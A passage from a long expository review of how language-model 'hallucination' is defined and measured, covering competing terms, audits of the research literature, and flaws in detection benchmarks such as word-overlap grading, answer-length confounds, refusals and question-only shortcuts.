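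Kim and colleagues count Reply D, the lucky guess "Jon Fosse", as correct. Ganesh and colleagues would class it as randomness, along with the unlucky guesses, which gives a developer a better idea of what the model will say next time.

Reply E repeats Murakami's name from a false document. If the model answers "Jon Fosse" without the document, reply E is an error despite knowledge, and removing the document would correct it. Simhi and colleagues produced similar errors by putting wrong answers in the prompt. If the model has not learned who won, removing the document would only make it guess.

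## The view that the term is too loosely used

Researchers disagree about whether a model that always answers "Haruki Murakami" is confabulating. Some writers think "hallucination" is just as confusing a term as "confabulation". Mike Caulfield, who developed a method called SIFT for checking online claims, wrote in 2025 that the word had become "nearly worthless" in discussions of language models. The programmer Simon Willison repeated the complaint with approval in *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate it?* (2025).

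According to Caulfield, "hallucination" first referred to models making things up with no basis in any known source, but people then began to apply it to "any error or imperfect summary". Two cases on Willison's blog show the difference. In one, from *36 posts tagged "hallucinations"*, Willison gave GPT-4.1 mini a PDF with one white page and one black page, and the model reported a red maple leaf and the silhouette of a cat. In the other, from December 2024, Google's AI overview described a film called *Encanto 2* and gave a release date. No such film existed, but the overview had taken the details from a website where fans post ideas for sequels.

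Some readers objected when Willison called the *Encanto* answer a hallucination, because the model had summarised the pages it was given. Willison conceded that this was "not a classic LLM hallucination" but still thought Google's system as a whole had hallucinated, since it made untrue statements about the world. In a similar example from Caulfield, Google's AI Mode sometimes gave the wrong answer about a photograph because it summarised web pages that contained misinformation.

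The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Caulfield recommends asking the model for the evidence for and against a claim, which makes it look at more sources. That would hardly help with the blank pages, a problem Willison solved by switching to the full GPT-4.1. Caulfield is less convincing on the word's history. Image researchers used "hallucination" for helpful invented detail in 2000, and in summarisation a hallucination could be true, so the word has no single original meaning to go back to.

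### Four audits of the literature

Four groups of researchers have checked how loosely the literature uses the word. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, for papers up to spring 2024 that mention hallucination, fabrication or confabulation. They found 164 and kept the 103 that were mainly about the subject. Of these, 87 try to measure hallucination but only 44 define it, so at least 43 try to measure it without defining it.

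To compare the definitions, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues recorded which of eight attributes each one used, such as confidence, falsity or contradiction of a source. They counted 31 combinations, which they call frameworks. This count makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because two definitions that differ in a single attribute count as different frameworks. Some of the variety also comes from differences between tasks. In summarisation, hallucination is mostly defined by comparing the output with a source, while definitions for chatbots also mention facts about the world, which is reasonable because a chatbot often has no source text.

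The list of attributes defines "plausibility" as the degree to which a text appears "factually incorrect or unbelievable", which is the opposite of what the word means.

Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, looked beyond computer science, searching 14 databases, including several medical ones, for work published between January 2013 and October 2023. Of 3,753 records, 333 gave a definition of hallucination or relied on one from another paper. Before ChatGPT, there were hardly any definitions outside computer science. By October 2023, 82 of the 333 concerned health, 88 academic work and only 7 question answering.

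Maleki and colleagues conclude that no consistent definition exists. Some of their evidence is weak. They contrast three descriptions of bad translations, "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate" and "abnormal and unrelated", which could easily describe the same fault. A better example is a *Forbes* article on their list, which uses "AI hallucination" to mean an unrealistic idea that people have about building human-level AI, rather than a model's output.

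*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) examined studies in which people judged whether outputs were hallucinated. An automated search of 12,418 papers published in language-processing conferences and journals between 2019 and 2024 found 731 that mentioned both hallucination and human evaluation. The researchers ranked these by how often the terms appeared, read the top 150, and kept 61 papers containing 64 evaluations.

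Only five of the 64 lacked a definition, but details were more often missing or unclear. For 11, it was unclear what the annotators compared the output with. Only six gave annotators examples. One medical study counted missing information as hallucination, which almost no other definition does. Another told annotators to mark a text if anything in it was "not correct" and added that "gibberish also gets this". An annotator could probably follow that rule, but it is unclear whether "correct" means true or in agreement with the source.

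*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, by Kim and colleagues (whose division of errors by rephrasing is described above), classifies all 91 papers on text that had "hallucination" in the title and appeared at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 40% define hallucination as any factual error, 35% as a confident or plausible error, 21% as disagreement with a source and 4% as inconsistency within a reply.

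They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Of these, 23 said that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work.

### What the audits can and cannot establish

The audits differ on how often researchers leave the word undefined. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put the share at 57%, but Schmidtová and colleagues put it at only 8%. Kim and colleagues assigned every paper to one of their four definitions and had no category for papers that didn't define the word. Maleki and colleagues can't give a share because they kept only records with definitions.

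Schmidtová and colleagues' figure of 8% is probably too low for the field as a whole, largely because of how they chose and read the papers. Researchers who employ annotators have to tell them something about what to look for. Schmidtová and colleagues also favoured papers that used the word "hallucination" often, and they accepted even very vague statements as definitions.

The audit by Kim and colleagues selected papers by title, so it misses studies that predict wrong answers but call the task "uncertainty estimation" or "error detection", even if their experiments are identical to those in the included papers. It also covers only five conferences and no journals, so it excludes the *Nature* article on semantic entropy.

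Sorting each paper into one category can also misrepresent it. Kim and colleagues list *HalluLens* under "any factual error", although its definition was meant to separate hallucination from factual error. They also list *HALoGEN* there, although it uses one standard for summaries and another for open questions.

Schmidtová and colleagues had one person read each paper, and two of them later rechecked all the entries. They didn't measure agreement between readers. At least 20 of the 64 evaluations they examined also lacked a measure of agreement.

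The survey of first authors is small, but the difference between 23 and 4 is too large to be a sampling accident. If the 24 were a random sample, the share of all first authors who had made the distinction would probably be between 7% and 36%. But those who replied may have been the ones who care most about definitions. A bigger problem is that the survey uses "uncertainty" for both what a model says, such as "I don't know", and what researchers calculate from its probabilities. An author could easily want to separate hallucination from one of these but not the other.

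The audits show that researchers use several incompatible definitions and that many papers give none, but their figures for the share of papers in each group are much less reliable.

### Confident errors in the definition, all errors in the data

A paper can also define the word clearly and then count something else. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* lists its classification of every paper, so we can check how often the definition matches the method. This table combines two of its lists:

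| Definition of hallucination | Separates it from uncertainty, at least partly | Uses uncertainty as a sign of it | Treats all errors alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident or plausible error (32 papers) | 15 | 7 | 10 |
| Any factual error (36) | 6 | 3 | 27 |
| Disagreement with a source (19) | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| Inconsistency within a reply (4) | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Ten of the 32 papers that define hallucination as a confident error treat all errors alike, which is the most common kind of mismatch. The seven papers in the middle column may be consistent, since a detector can use a model's internal uncertainty to find errors that the model states without hedging. Definitions seem to make some difference, since nearly half of the papers with a confidence-based definition separate hallucination from uncertainty, compared with a sixth of those that count any factual error as hallucination.

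Even the ten may include some false positives. One possible example is *TreeCut*, a set of maths problems that have no answer. Declining is the right reply to such a problem, so marking replies right or wrong would already separate abstentions from errors.

The mismatch is clearer in OpenAI's post about why models hallucinate, which defines hallucinations as confident errors but reports a rate that includes hedged errors.

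Kim and colleagues make a similar slip in the paper that reports the audit. They write in the introduction that a model replying "I don't know" is "expressing uncertainty (UNK), not hallucinating". But their labelling rule, described above, counts that reply as a hallucination if the model then answers a rephrased question correctly.

The *Nature* article on semantic entropy also scores its method on more errors than the method is meant to detect, but it acknowledges this, so readers can allow for it. OpenAI's post doesn't mention that its rate includes errors outside its definition.

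### Replacing the word

Some critics object to the word itself, however carefully researchers define it. Maleki and colleagues report two objections that Østergaard and colleagues raised in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. The first is that a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, but a language model has no senses and its errors come from its data and prompts. The second is that the word uses a symptom of mental illness to describe a machine's faults, which could add to the stigma that patients face.

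The comparison with human hallucination also fits badly with the idea that a hallucination is a wrong answer. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues mention "veridical hallucinations", in which someone hallucinates but the experience happens to be accurate. These still count as hallucinations because they have no outside cause. The closest counterpart in a language model would be a true claim without support.

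"Fabrication" is a popular alternative. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reports that about 40% of the practitioners surveyed by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues preferred it. All 171 respondents worked on language processing or AI, so the survey provides little evidence of what doctors or the general public would prefer. Maleki and colleagues recommend "fact fabrication".

A replacement for "hallucination" would still need a definition. Maleki and colleagues found three papers that use "fabrication" for ChatGPT's output. One uses it for outputs that may be inaccurate because they are predicted statistically, without human-like reasoning. Another uses it for text that is "cogent but not necessarily true", which would also cover most sensible writing. The third doesn't define it. "Fabrication" also excludes errors that a model copied, such as a release date for *Encanto 2* that fans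 had made up.

"Confabulation" is a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory, without any intent to deceive. Its supporters like the emphasis on missing knowledge. Maleki and colleagues object that the word, like "delusion", is also associated with mental illness, so it doesn't solve the problem of stigma. Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term because they think "confabulation" fits only one kind of error. Researchers already use "confabulation" for opposite kinds of error, so it would have to be redefined before it could clarify anything.

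A commenter on Astral Codex Ten has a different worry, namely that "confabulating" sounds like an attempt to make the fault seem harmless.

Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* introduces a 2024 argument by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, who build on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay "On Bullshit". In Frankfurt's account, a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them, while a bullshitter may say something true but hides that he isn't trying to get things right. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that a program like ChatGPT can't care about truth, and that its makers designed it to produce text that looks as if it were meant to be true. They conclude that "bullshit" describes its output better than "hallucination", which suggests that the program tried to perceive the world and failed. They think the word matters because such metaphors shape what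 policymakers and the public expect of the technology.

Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that Frankfurt's concept applies to agents, and ChatGPT isn't one. By Frankfurt's definition, a bullshitter must be trying to deceive people about what he is doing. Hicks, Humphries and Slater can answer that indifference to truth is the more important part of the definition, and a program can lack concern for the truth.

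A practical objection that is harder to answer is that the argument applies to everything a model writes, true or false, so every model would have a bullshit rate of 100%. The word "bullshit" may be useful for warning the public, but it can't replace "hallucination" in a study that compares models or detectors.

Astral Codex Ten suggests the word "guess", arguing that training rewards models for guessing. One commenter objected that models often know the answer but get their "wires crossed", and give the right answer when asked again. Another replied that this makes no sense for a program that only predicts the next token. The experiments on errors that models make despite knowing the answer support the first commenter's objection, at least if "knowing" means reliably giving the right answer under other prompts. "Guess" also doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones, since many guesses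 are right.

The plainest term is "error". It can be used without a theory of what happens inside the model, and often all that matters is whether the output is wrong. Willison quotes Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on a German ruling that made Google liable for errors in its AI overviews. They compare Google with a company that hires people to write summaries and is liable for their inaccuracies. Liability in such cases doesn't depend on whether the inaccuracies were hallucinations.

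However, "error" is so broad that it covers both a misspelling and an invented court case. Summarisation researchers couldn't use it for additions that are true but missing from the source article. The term also still requires a standard of correctness, which is a problem when a benchmark's answers are outdated.

This is how four of the words apply to the five replies about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. "Confabulation" isn't included because whether it applies depends on whose definition is used and on the model's output when the question is repeated.

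| Word | A: "Haruki Murakami" | B: "Perhaps Haruki Murakami, but I am not sure" | C: "I don't know" | D: "Jon Fosse", by luck | E: "Haruki Murakami", from a false document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | If the model made it up | If the model made it up | No | Unclear | No |
| Bullshit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guess | If the model was unsure | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Error | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

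Only "error" divides the replies as a correctness label does when researchers count abstentions separately. The other words would each require new labels.

### Is a stated definition enough?

Many researchers reply that the word doesn't matter as long as they state what they count in each study. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, accept much of the criticism but point out that, whatever the term, people still encounter confident falsehoods and have to decide what to do about them.

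Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that a definition specify what the output is compared with, whether a claim must contradict that source or merely lack support in it, and how many types of error there are. It should also include examples. "An answer that does not match the stored reference answer, with abstentions counted separately" does well by this standard. The source is the answer key, a mismatch is enough, and there is one type of error. So the broad use that Caulfield complains about can be precise. It becomes loose when readers can't tell that a study has adopted it, or when the study switches to another meaning partway through.

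A stated definition works well within a single study, where researchers score every detector on the same labels, but less well when people use the results outside that study.

The scale devised by Müller and colleagues shows how this can happen. They define hallucination as a property of a model's output, but their questionnaire measures "perceived reliability", or how trustworthy people find the output. In the main test, 193 participants used language models and rated them on ten statements. Nobody checked whether the answers were true. Müller and colleagues say so plainly and list six things that their study doesn't claim, including that it detects hallucinations. A careful reader of the paper won't be misled, but anyone who hears only that a model scored high on the "System Hallucination Scale" will probably think it did badly, when a higher score means that people found the model more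 reliable.

News coverage of OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025 similarly relied on a figure that OpenAI had not clearly defined. OpenAI tested o3 and two other models on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. Its report explained the "hallucination rate" as "checking how often the model hallucinated", which is circular. The rate was 33% for o3, 48% for o4-mini and 16% for the older o1, while accuracy was 59%, 36% and 47% respectively. Willison doubted that the result deserved the dozens of headlines it produced about the new models hallucinating far more than earlier ones.

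If accuracy is a share of all questions, the published figures are compatible with three different meanings of the rate. They imply these numbers of wrong answers per 100 questions:

| The rate is a share of | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 33 | 48 | 16 |
| Questions the model tried to answer | 29 | 33 | 9 |
| Questions it did not answer correctly | 14 | 31 | 8 |

The headlines were right that o3 gave more wrong answers than o1 did, as every row shows. But depending on the row, the ratio is anywhere from about 1.6 to 3.2, and o4-mini was either slightly worse than o3 or more than twice as bad.

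Hallucination rates from different studies are hard to combine in a survey even when every study states its definition. In the earlier sections, the rate of 73% to 79% for the systems that summarised BBC articles is a share of summaries, and it also counts true statements. The 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini is a share of questions, and the 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview is a share of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. An average of the three would be meaningless, and listing them in one column would make Gemini look worse than the summarisers without justification.

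Combining definitions can also hide their differences. Maleki and colleagues grouped their 333 definitions by field and had ChatGPT 3.5 extract the key points of each group. The resulting lists are rather similar, and most mention accuracy or factual correctness. The list for summarisation includes both "factual accuracy" and fidelity to the source, although several definitions in that group concern only the source, so that under them a true statement missing from the source would be a hallucination.

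Publishing the underlying labels would help more than agreeing on a term. Anyone can calculate all three rates in the table above from the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers. Later researchers could also separate hedged errors from unhedged ones if they had a label for each answer. Schmidtová and colleagues found that only 20 of the papers they examined had released any such data.

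## Whether detection scores measure correctness

A detector's AUROC measures how well it finds wrong answers only if the correctness labels are right. Even with perfect labels, a detector could score well by picking up something that often accompanies errors, such as a long answer or an obscure topic. A main attraction of defining hallucination as a wrong answer is that wrong answers are easy to count, so both problems affect whether the definition is worth using.

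### Grading by word overlap

Many detection studies grade answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap originally meant for summaries. It uses the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both the answer and the reference. If the series has $L$ words, the answer has $m$ and the reference has $n$, the score is $2L/(m+n)$. Studies commonly mark an answer as wrong if it scores below 0.3.

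*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both mistakes this rule can make. When asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". The reference was "1813", so the score is 2/13, or 0.15, and the rule marks a correct answer wrong. With a one-word reference, it does this to every correct answer of six words or more. When asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had, the model said "23 episodes". The reference was "24 episodes", so the score is 0.5 and the rule marks a wrong answer correct.

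Janiak and colleagues had three people judge each of 200 answers that a Mistral model gave to questions from NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. They then graded the same answers by word overlap and with a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, which saw the reference answers. Both methods flagged 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, but 40% of the answers flagged by word overlap were wrong, compared with 74% for the model judge. The published figures are consistent with a sample of 70 wrong answers in which each method flagged 67 of them, word overlap also flagged 100 right answers, and the model judge also flagged 24.

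Janiak and colleagues deliberately collected the 200 answers from cases where the two methods disagreed. The methods can't have disagreed on all 200, because both caught nearly all of the wrong answers. Still, disagreements were far more common than in ordinary data, so word overlap usually does better than the 40% suggests. Across all of Mistral's answers to three sets of questions, about 63% of those that word overlap flagged were also wrong according to the model judge. This rose to 74% when the prompt included five worked examples, which showed Mistral how short its answers should be.

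### How far the scores fell

Janiak and colleagues then tested published detectors with both sets of labels. AUROC fell most for perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to its own answer. For Mistral on NQ-Open, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 with the word-overlap labels to 0.584 with the model judge's labels.

The paper's abstract describes this as a drop of 45.9%, which is the difference of 0.268 divided by the lower score. A drop is normally measured against the starting score, which gives 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing scores 0.5, not zero. Perplexity's apparent advantage over guessing fell by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

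That was the worst case. This table gives averages over the three sets of questions, without worked examples in the prompt. Eigenscore measures how much a model's activations vary between several answers to the same question.

| Detector | Llama, word overlap | Llama, model judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
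| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

For Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy did slightly better with the model judge. Answer length, shown in the last row, explains much of the trouble with Mistral. Under word overlap, length detected "hallucinations" better than any of the published methods in the table. Mistral tended to answer in full sentences, and word overlap marked only 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers as right, whereas the model judge accepted 39%. On that dataset, the word-overlap label mostly separated long answers from short ones, so length alone reached an AUROC of 0.934.

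### Random mistakes and shared ones

Bad labels don't always flatter a detector. Suppose that a share $a$ of the answers marked wrong really are wrong, that a share $b$ of those marked right really are right, and that the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores. Then

$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (a + b - 1)\,(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5).$$

With $a = b = 0.9$, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 would score 0.78. Every detector's advantage over guessing shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

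*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that the ranking is no longer reliable when the grader and the detector share a bias. In the extreme case, a grader marks every long answer wrong and every short one right. A detector that uses only length then gets a perfect AUROC of 1, even if length is unrelated to correctness.

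Real detectors share this bias against long answers. One simple method scores an answer by its probability, which is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of three tokens gets 0.73 and an answer of ten tokens gets 0.35, so the longer answer looks much less certain. Grading by word overlap also penalises long answers. When Santilli and colleagues compared eight detection methods under seven graders, the ranking of the methods changed with the grader. Simple measures of length were competitive under word overlap but came last under model judges. The model judges' grades also matched human grades best on a sample of 450 answers.

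Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using models to judge answers, but warn that these judges can also share biases with detectors. If the same model grades the answers and supplies the detector's score, it may make the same mistakes in both roles. Researchers can reduce this risk by using a different model as the judge and having people check a sample of its labels.

### What to do with "I don't know"

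A grader also has to decide how to treat refusals. Orgad and colleagues left them out, while Janiak and colleagues counted them as hallucinations. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* puts them in a separate category with other expressions of uncertainty.

Whether refusals count as hallucinations matters most for models that often decline to answer. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama declined 692 of 3,610 questions from NQ-Open and 924 of 4,150 from SQuAD. SQuAD's questions are about Wikipedia passages, which the models were not shown. On both datasets, about 27% of the replies that Janiak and colleagues counted as hallucinations were refusals.

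When refusals make up a share $r$ of the supposed hallucinations, the AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = r \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{refusals}} + (1 - r) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong answers}}.$$

If a detector has an AUROC of 0.70 on wrong answers and 0.95 on refusals, counting refusals raises its overall score from 0.70 to 0.77 when $r = 0.27$. Counting refusals can also lower a score. When a model says "I don't know" in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is zero, so the reply gets the lowest possible risk score under that method. If the detector's AUROC on refusals were 0.10, its overall score would fall from 0.70 to 0.54, although it would be no worse at finding wrong answers.

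Kim and colleagues add that as models learn to decline more often, most of the remaining errors will be confident ones, and uncertainty visible in the output is least useful for detecting those. A study that keeps counting refusals as hallucinations could then report steady or rising detection scores while real errors became harder to catch. Leaving refusals out avoids this but hides how often the model declines, so it is better to compare wrong answers with right ones and report the number of refusals next to the result.

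### Answer keys with gaps

A simple remedy for the problem with long answers is to accept any answer that contains the reference. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* for questions about capitals, countries and official languages in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They checked 750 of the resulting labels by hand and found that over 95% were correct in English and, on average, over 88% in the other languages.

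That difference could distort a comparison between languages. Suppose the grader's mistakes are random and equally common among answers marked right and wrong. By the formula above, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 would score about 0.82 with labels that are 95% accurate and 0.77 with labels that are 88% accurate, so it would seem to do worse outside English only because the labels were worse. Datta and colleagues found that detectors' performance falls much less than the models' accuracy when the questions are not in English, and random label errors would strengthen that finding.

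However, the errors may not be random. A language model translated the questions and reference answers, and about 90% of the translations the researchers checked were correct. Most of the mistakes were typing errors or variant spellings of names. A little-known town is probably more likely to have several spellings in Bengali and to be unfamiliar to the model. A detector that only responded to unfamiliar names would then score higher for predicting spelling mismatches.

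An answer key can also be incomplete. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) gives an example from ParaRel, a set of factual questions on 31 topics. The benchmark lists physics as the field of Daniel Bernoulli, who also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. Another benchmark includes the question "What is a TV action show?" with a single Japanese series as the answer.

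These gaps affect whole groups of questions, unlike random mistakes. A detector trained on the labels can learn that answers to questions about someone's field of work are usually marked wrong. This pattern holds in the benchmark, so learning it raises the detector's AUROC, but it doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. Better graders won't fix this, because the error is in the reference answer, as it is when a stored answer is out of date.

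### Length as a rival detector

Better labels don't entirely remove the influence of length. When the prompt included worked examples and the model judge supplied the labels, Janiak and colleagues found that the average length of Mistral's ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy, 0.694 for Eigenscore and 0.635 for perplexity. For Llama, the variation in length between samples had an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy.

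This conflicts with the results of Santilli and colleagues, in which length ranked last under model judges. Counting refusals as hallucinations may explain part of the difference, since "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than "Paris". It can't explain all of it, because Mistral declined only 11 of 3,842 TriviaQA questions and the length of a single answer still scored 0.729 there.

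The prompt is a more likely reason. Janiak and colleagues told the models to answer as briefly as possible, and they suggest that a model follows this instruction more reliably when it is confident. In a separate test with this prompt, wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as right ones. With a prompt for detailed answers, the average lengths were practically the same. How well length predicts errors can therefore depend on the prompt.

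Answer length also correlated strongly with the scores of some more elaborate detectors. Its correlation with Eigenscore was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Eigenscore may measure more than length, but anyone who proposes such a detector should show that it works on answers of equal length.

### What the question gives away

Some questions are much easier than others, so a program can predict errors without looking at the model or its answer. To measure how well this works, Seo and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer questions from several benchmarks, then gave only the questions to sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters. They trained a classifier on sBERT's output to predict which questions Llama would get right. An encoder this small stores little knowledge and has no information about Llama, so any success must come from patterns in the questions.

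Llama's accuracy varied with the type and topic of the question. On Mintaka, a set of trivia questions, it got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those that asked for a number. On ParaRel, its accuracy was very high on some topics and very low on others.

The table compares the question-only classifier with a probe on Llama's activations. In the controlled versions, Seo and colleagues removed question types that are easy to guess (HotpotQA), tested on topics absent from the classifiers' training data (ParaRel and Explain), or did both (Mintaka). Explain requires longer descriptions, while the other three datasets require short answers.

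| Dataset | Question only | Probe | Question only, controlled | Probe, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On the original datasets, predicting errors from the question alone gives about 55% to 85% of the probe's advantage over guessing. The share is highest on ParaRel, where the probe's AUROC of 0.89 is less impressive because a program with no access to the model reaches 0.83.

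Seo and colleagues subtract the question-only AUROC from the probe's and treat the difference as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This is only a rough estimate, because information from the question overlaps with information about what the model knows. If a probe used only the model's knowledge and scored a perfect 1.0 on ParaRel, the difference would still be only 0.17, because the question alone scores 0.83. The difference measures how much the probe improves on the question-only score, not how much it relies on the question.

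The controlled results are also ambiguous. The probe's score on ParaRel fell from 0.89 to 0.70 partly because it could no longer use shortcuts, but probes also tend to do worse on any unfamiliar kind of question. The probe's controlled scores are still higher than the question-only scores on all four datasets, so the activations seem to contain some information about the model's knowledge.

One of the paper's methods supports this. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and used only the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On ParaRel's unseen topics, this scored 0.73, slightly more than the probe, which used 4,096 numbers. The instruction helps because an ordinary reply often starts by repeating the question. When asked to explain *Breaking Dawn*, for example, the model would begin with the book's title, and a high probability for those words is little evidence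 of what it knows. With the instruction, its most likely first token was "Tw", the start of "Twilight", the name of the series.

These experiments test predictions made before the model answers. A detector that runs afterwards can also use the answer, so it may depend less on the question. Question difficulty is also a useful signal for some purposes. A company whose customers ask the same mix of questions as the benchmark would benefit from a warning that questions about numbers often go wrong. But difficulty can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

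### How benchmarks get their wrong answers

In the studies discussed so far, the models made their own mistakes. Other benchmarks supply ready-made wrong answers, which creates further shortcuts. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tests 22 detectors on six benchmarks and reports that four of the benchmarks put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. A program that only compared the wording of the answers, without using a model's activations, scored 0.98 on one of the four, HaluEval, and between 0.69 and 0.89 on the other three.

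The comparison is less damaging than 0.98 suggests, because the program uses the reference answer and is therefore a grader rather than a detector. The objection is decisive if the detector also has the correct answer in its prompt, but if the detector sees only one answer at a time, the result proves only that right and wrong answers differ in wording. A fairer control would be a text classifier that sees the question and one answer but no reference.

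The other two benchmarks, HaluBench and RAGTruth, had no answers in the prompt. On HaluBench, two probes trained on labelled examples reached about 0.91, while methods that need no labels stayed near chance. On RAGTruth, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark for detectors based on activations, but *Grounding Probes* reached 0.86 on it with such a detector. Their low scores may be due more to their set-up than to the benchmark, since they used 500 examples and held out only a fifth of them for testing.

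In *Mycelium*, an October 2026 study of detection benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov argue that a score describes one detector on one benchmark, and that scores from different benchmarks are comparable only if the labels, units and sources of error are similar. Some benchmarks collect a model's ordinary mistakes. Others provoke mistakes, for instance by withholding a document the model needs, or insert false statements into a text. A detector that finds inserted statements may be recognising how they were inserted rather than that they are false.

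The unit of measurement can matter just as much. In some benchmarks, the detector must mark the false words in a reply. In one example from Belikova and Rykov, the same marking scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark scores characters, words, names or sentences and on how it measures agreement. They also show that their own metric gives a perfect score for marking a single character in each false passage, while an overlap-based metric gives the same marking 0.03. They recommend reporting both kinds of metric.

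### What geometric detectors respond to

Changing one feature of a reply at a time is a more direct way to find out what a detector measures. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) did this in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* for three "geometric" statistics, which describe the shape of a model's internal activity. The hidden score measures the volume that the tokens' activations span, matrix entropy measures how evenly those activations spread across directions, and the attention score measures how much each token attends to itself.

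They wrote replies with a template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", for multiplication, historical dates and counting words. They then introduced one fault at a time and fed the text to Llama-3.1-8B. These are the AUROCs for the most severe version of each fault, with the three subjects combined:

| Change to the reply | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
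| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Reply cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Repetitions that contradict each other | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| A word such as "probably" added | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

All three statistics detected an irrelevant reply far more easily than a wrong number. They even responded more to a correct number preceded by "probably" than to a wrong one, though the hedged answer isn't a hallucination if the word means a wrong answer. A benchmark whose wrong answers are often off-topic or incomplete could therefore give these detectors high scores that would not carry over to plausible errors such as "Haruki Murakami".

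On multiplication alone, however, the statistics detected badly wrong products with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.92. Combining the subjects lowered the AUROCs because each statistic's typical value differs more between arithmetic and history than between right and wrong answers.

Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each reply with altered copies of itself. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the stated number and computed the statistic for each copy. If $f$ is the value for the original reply, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for the six copies, the corrected score is

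$$f^* = \frac{f - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the copies score 10, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 14, and the original scores 7. Then $\mu = 12$, $\sigma \approx 1.29$ and $f^* \approx -3.9$, so the original stands out from the copies, as a correct answer should. With this correction, the AUROCs for the mildest errors in the combined set rose from about 0.55 to between 0.89 and 0.96.

This is good evidence that the activations contain information about the particular number, since the question and the wording stay the same. But the researchers wrote the errors themselves. When a model makes its own mistake, the wrong number may be the most probable one for the model, and it could then stand out in the activations just as a correct number does. The reported scores are also somewhat too high, because each comes from the best-performing of the model's 32 layers.

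### Probes trained on invented names

The best evidence that detectors can find false content in a model's own writing comes from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025). The researchers had models write long, detailed answers, then used Claude with web search to check details such as names, dates and citations. They gave each token the label of the detail it belonged to. They then trained two kinds of detector on the models' activations, a linear probe and a probe combined with small trainable changes to the model (LoRA).

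These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact consists of requests for detailed factual answers, and HealthBench consists of medical questions that were not in the probes' training data.

| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
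| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

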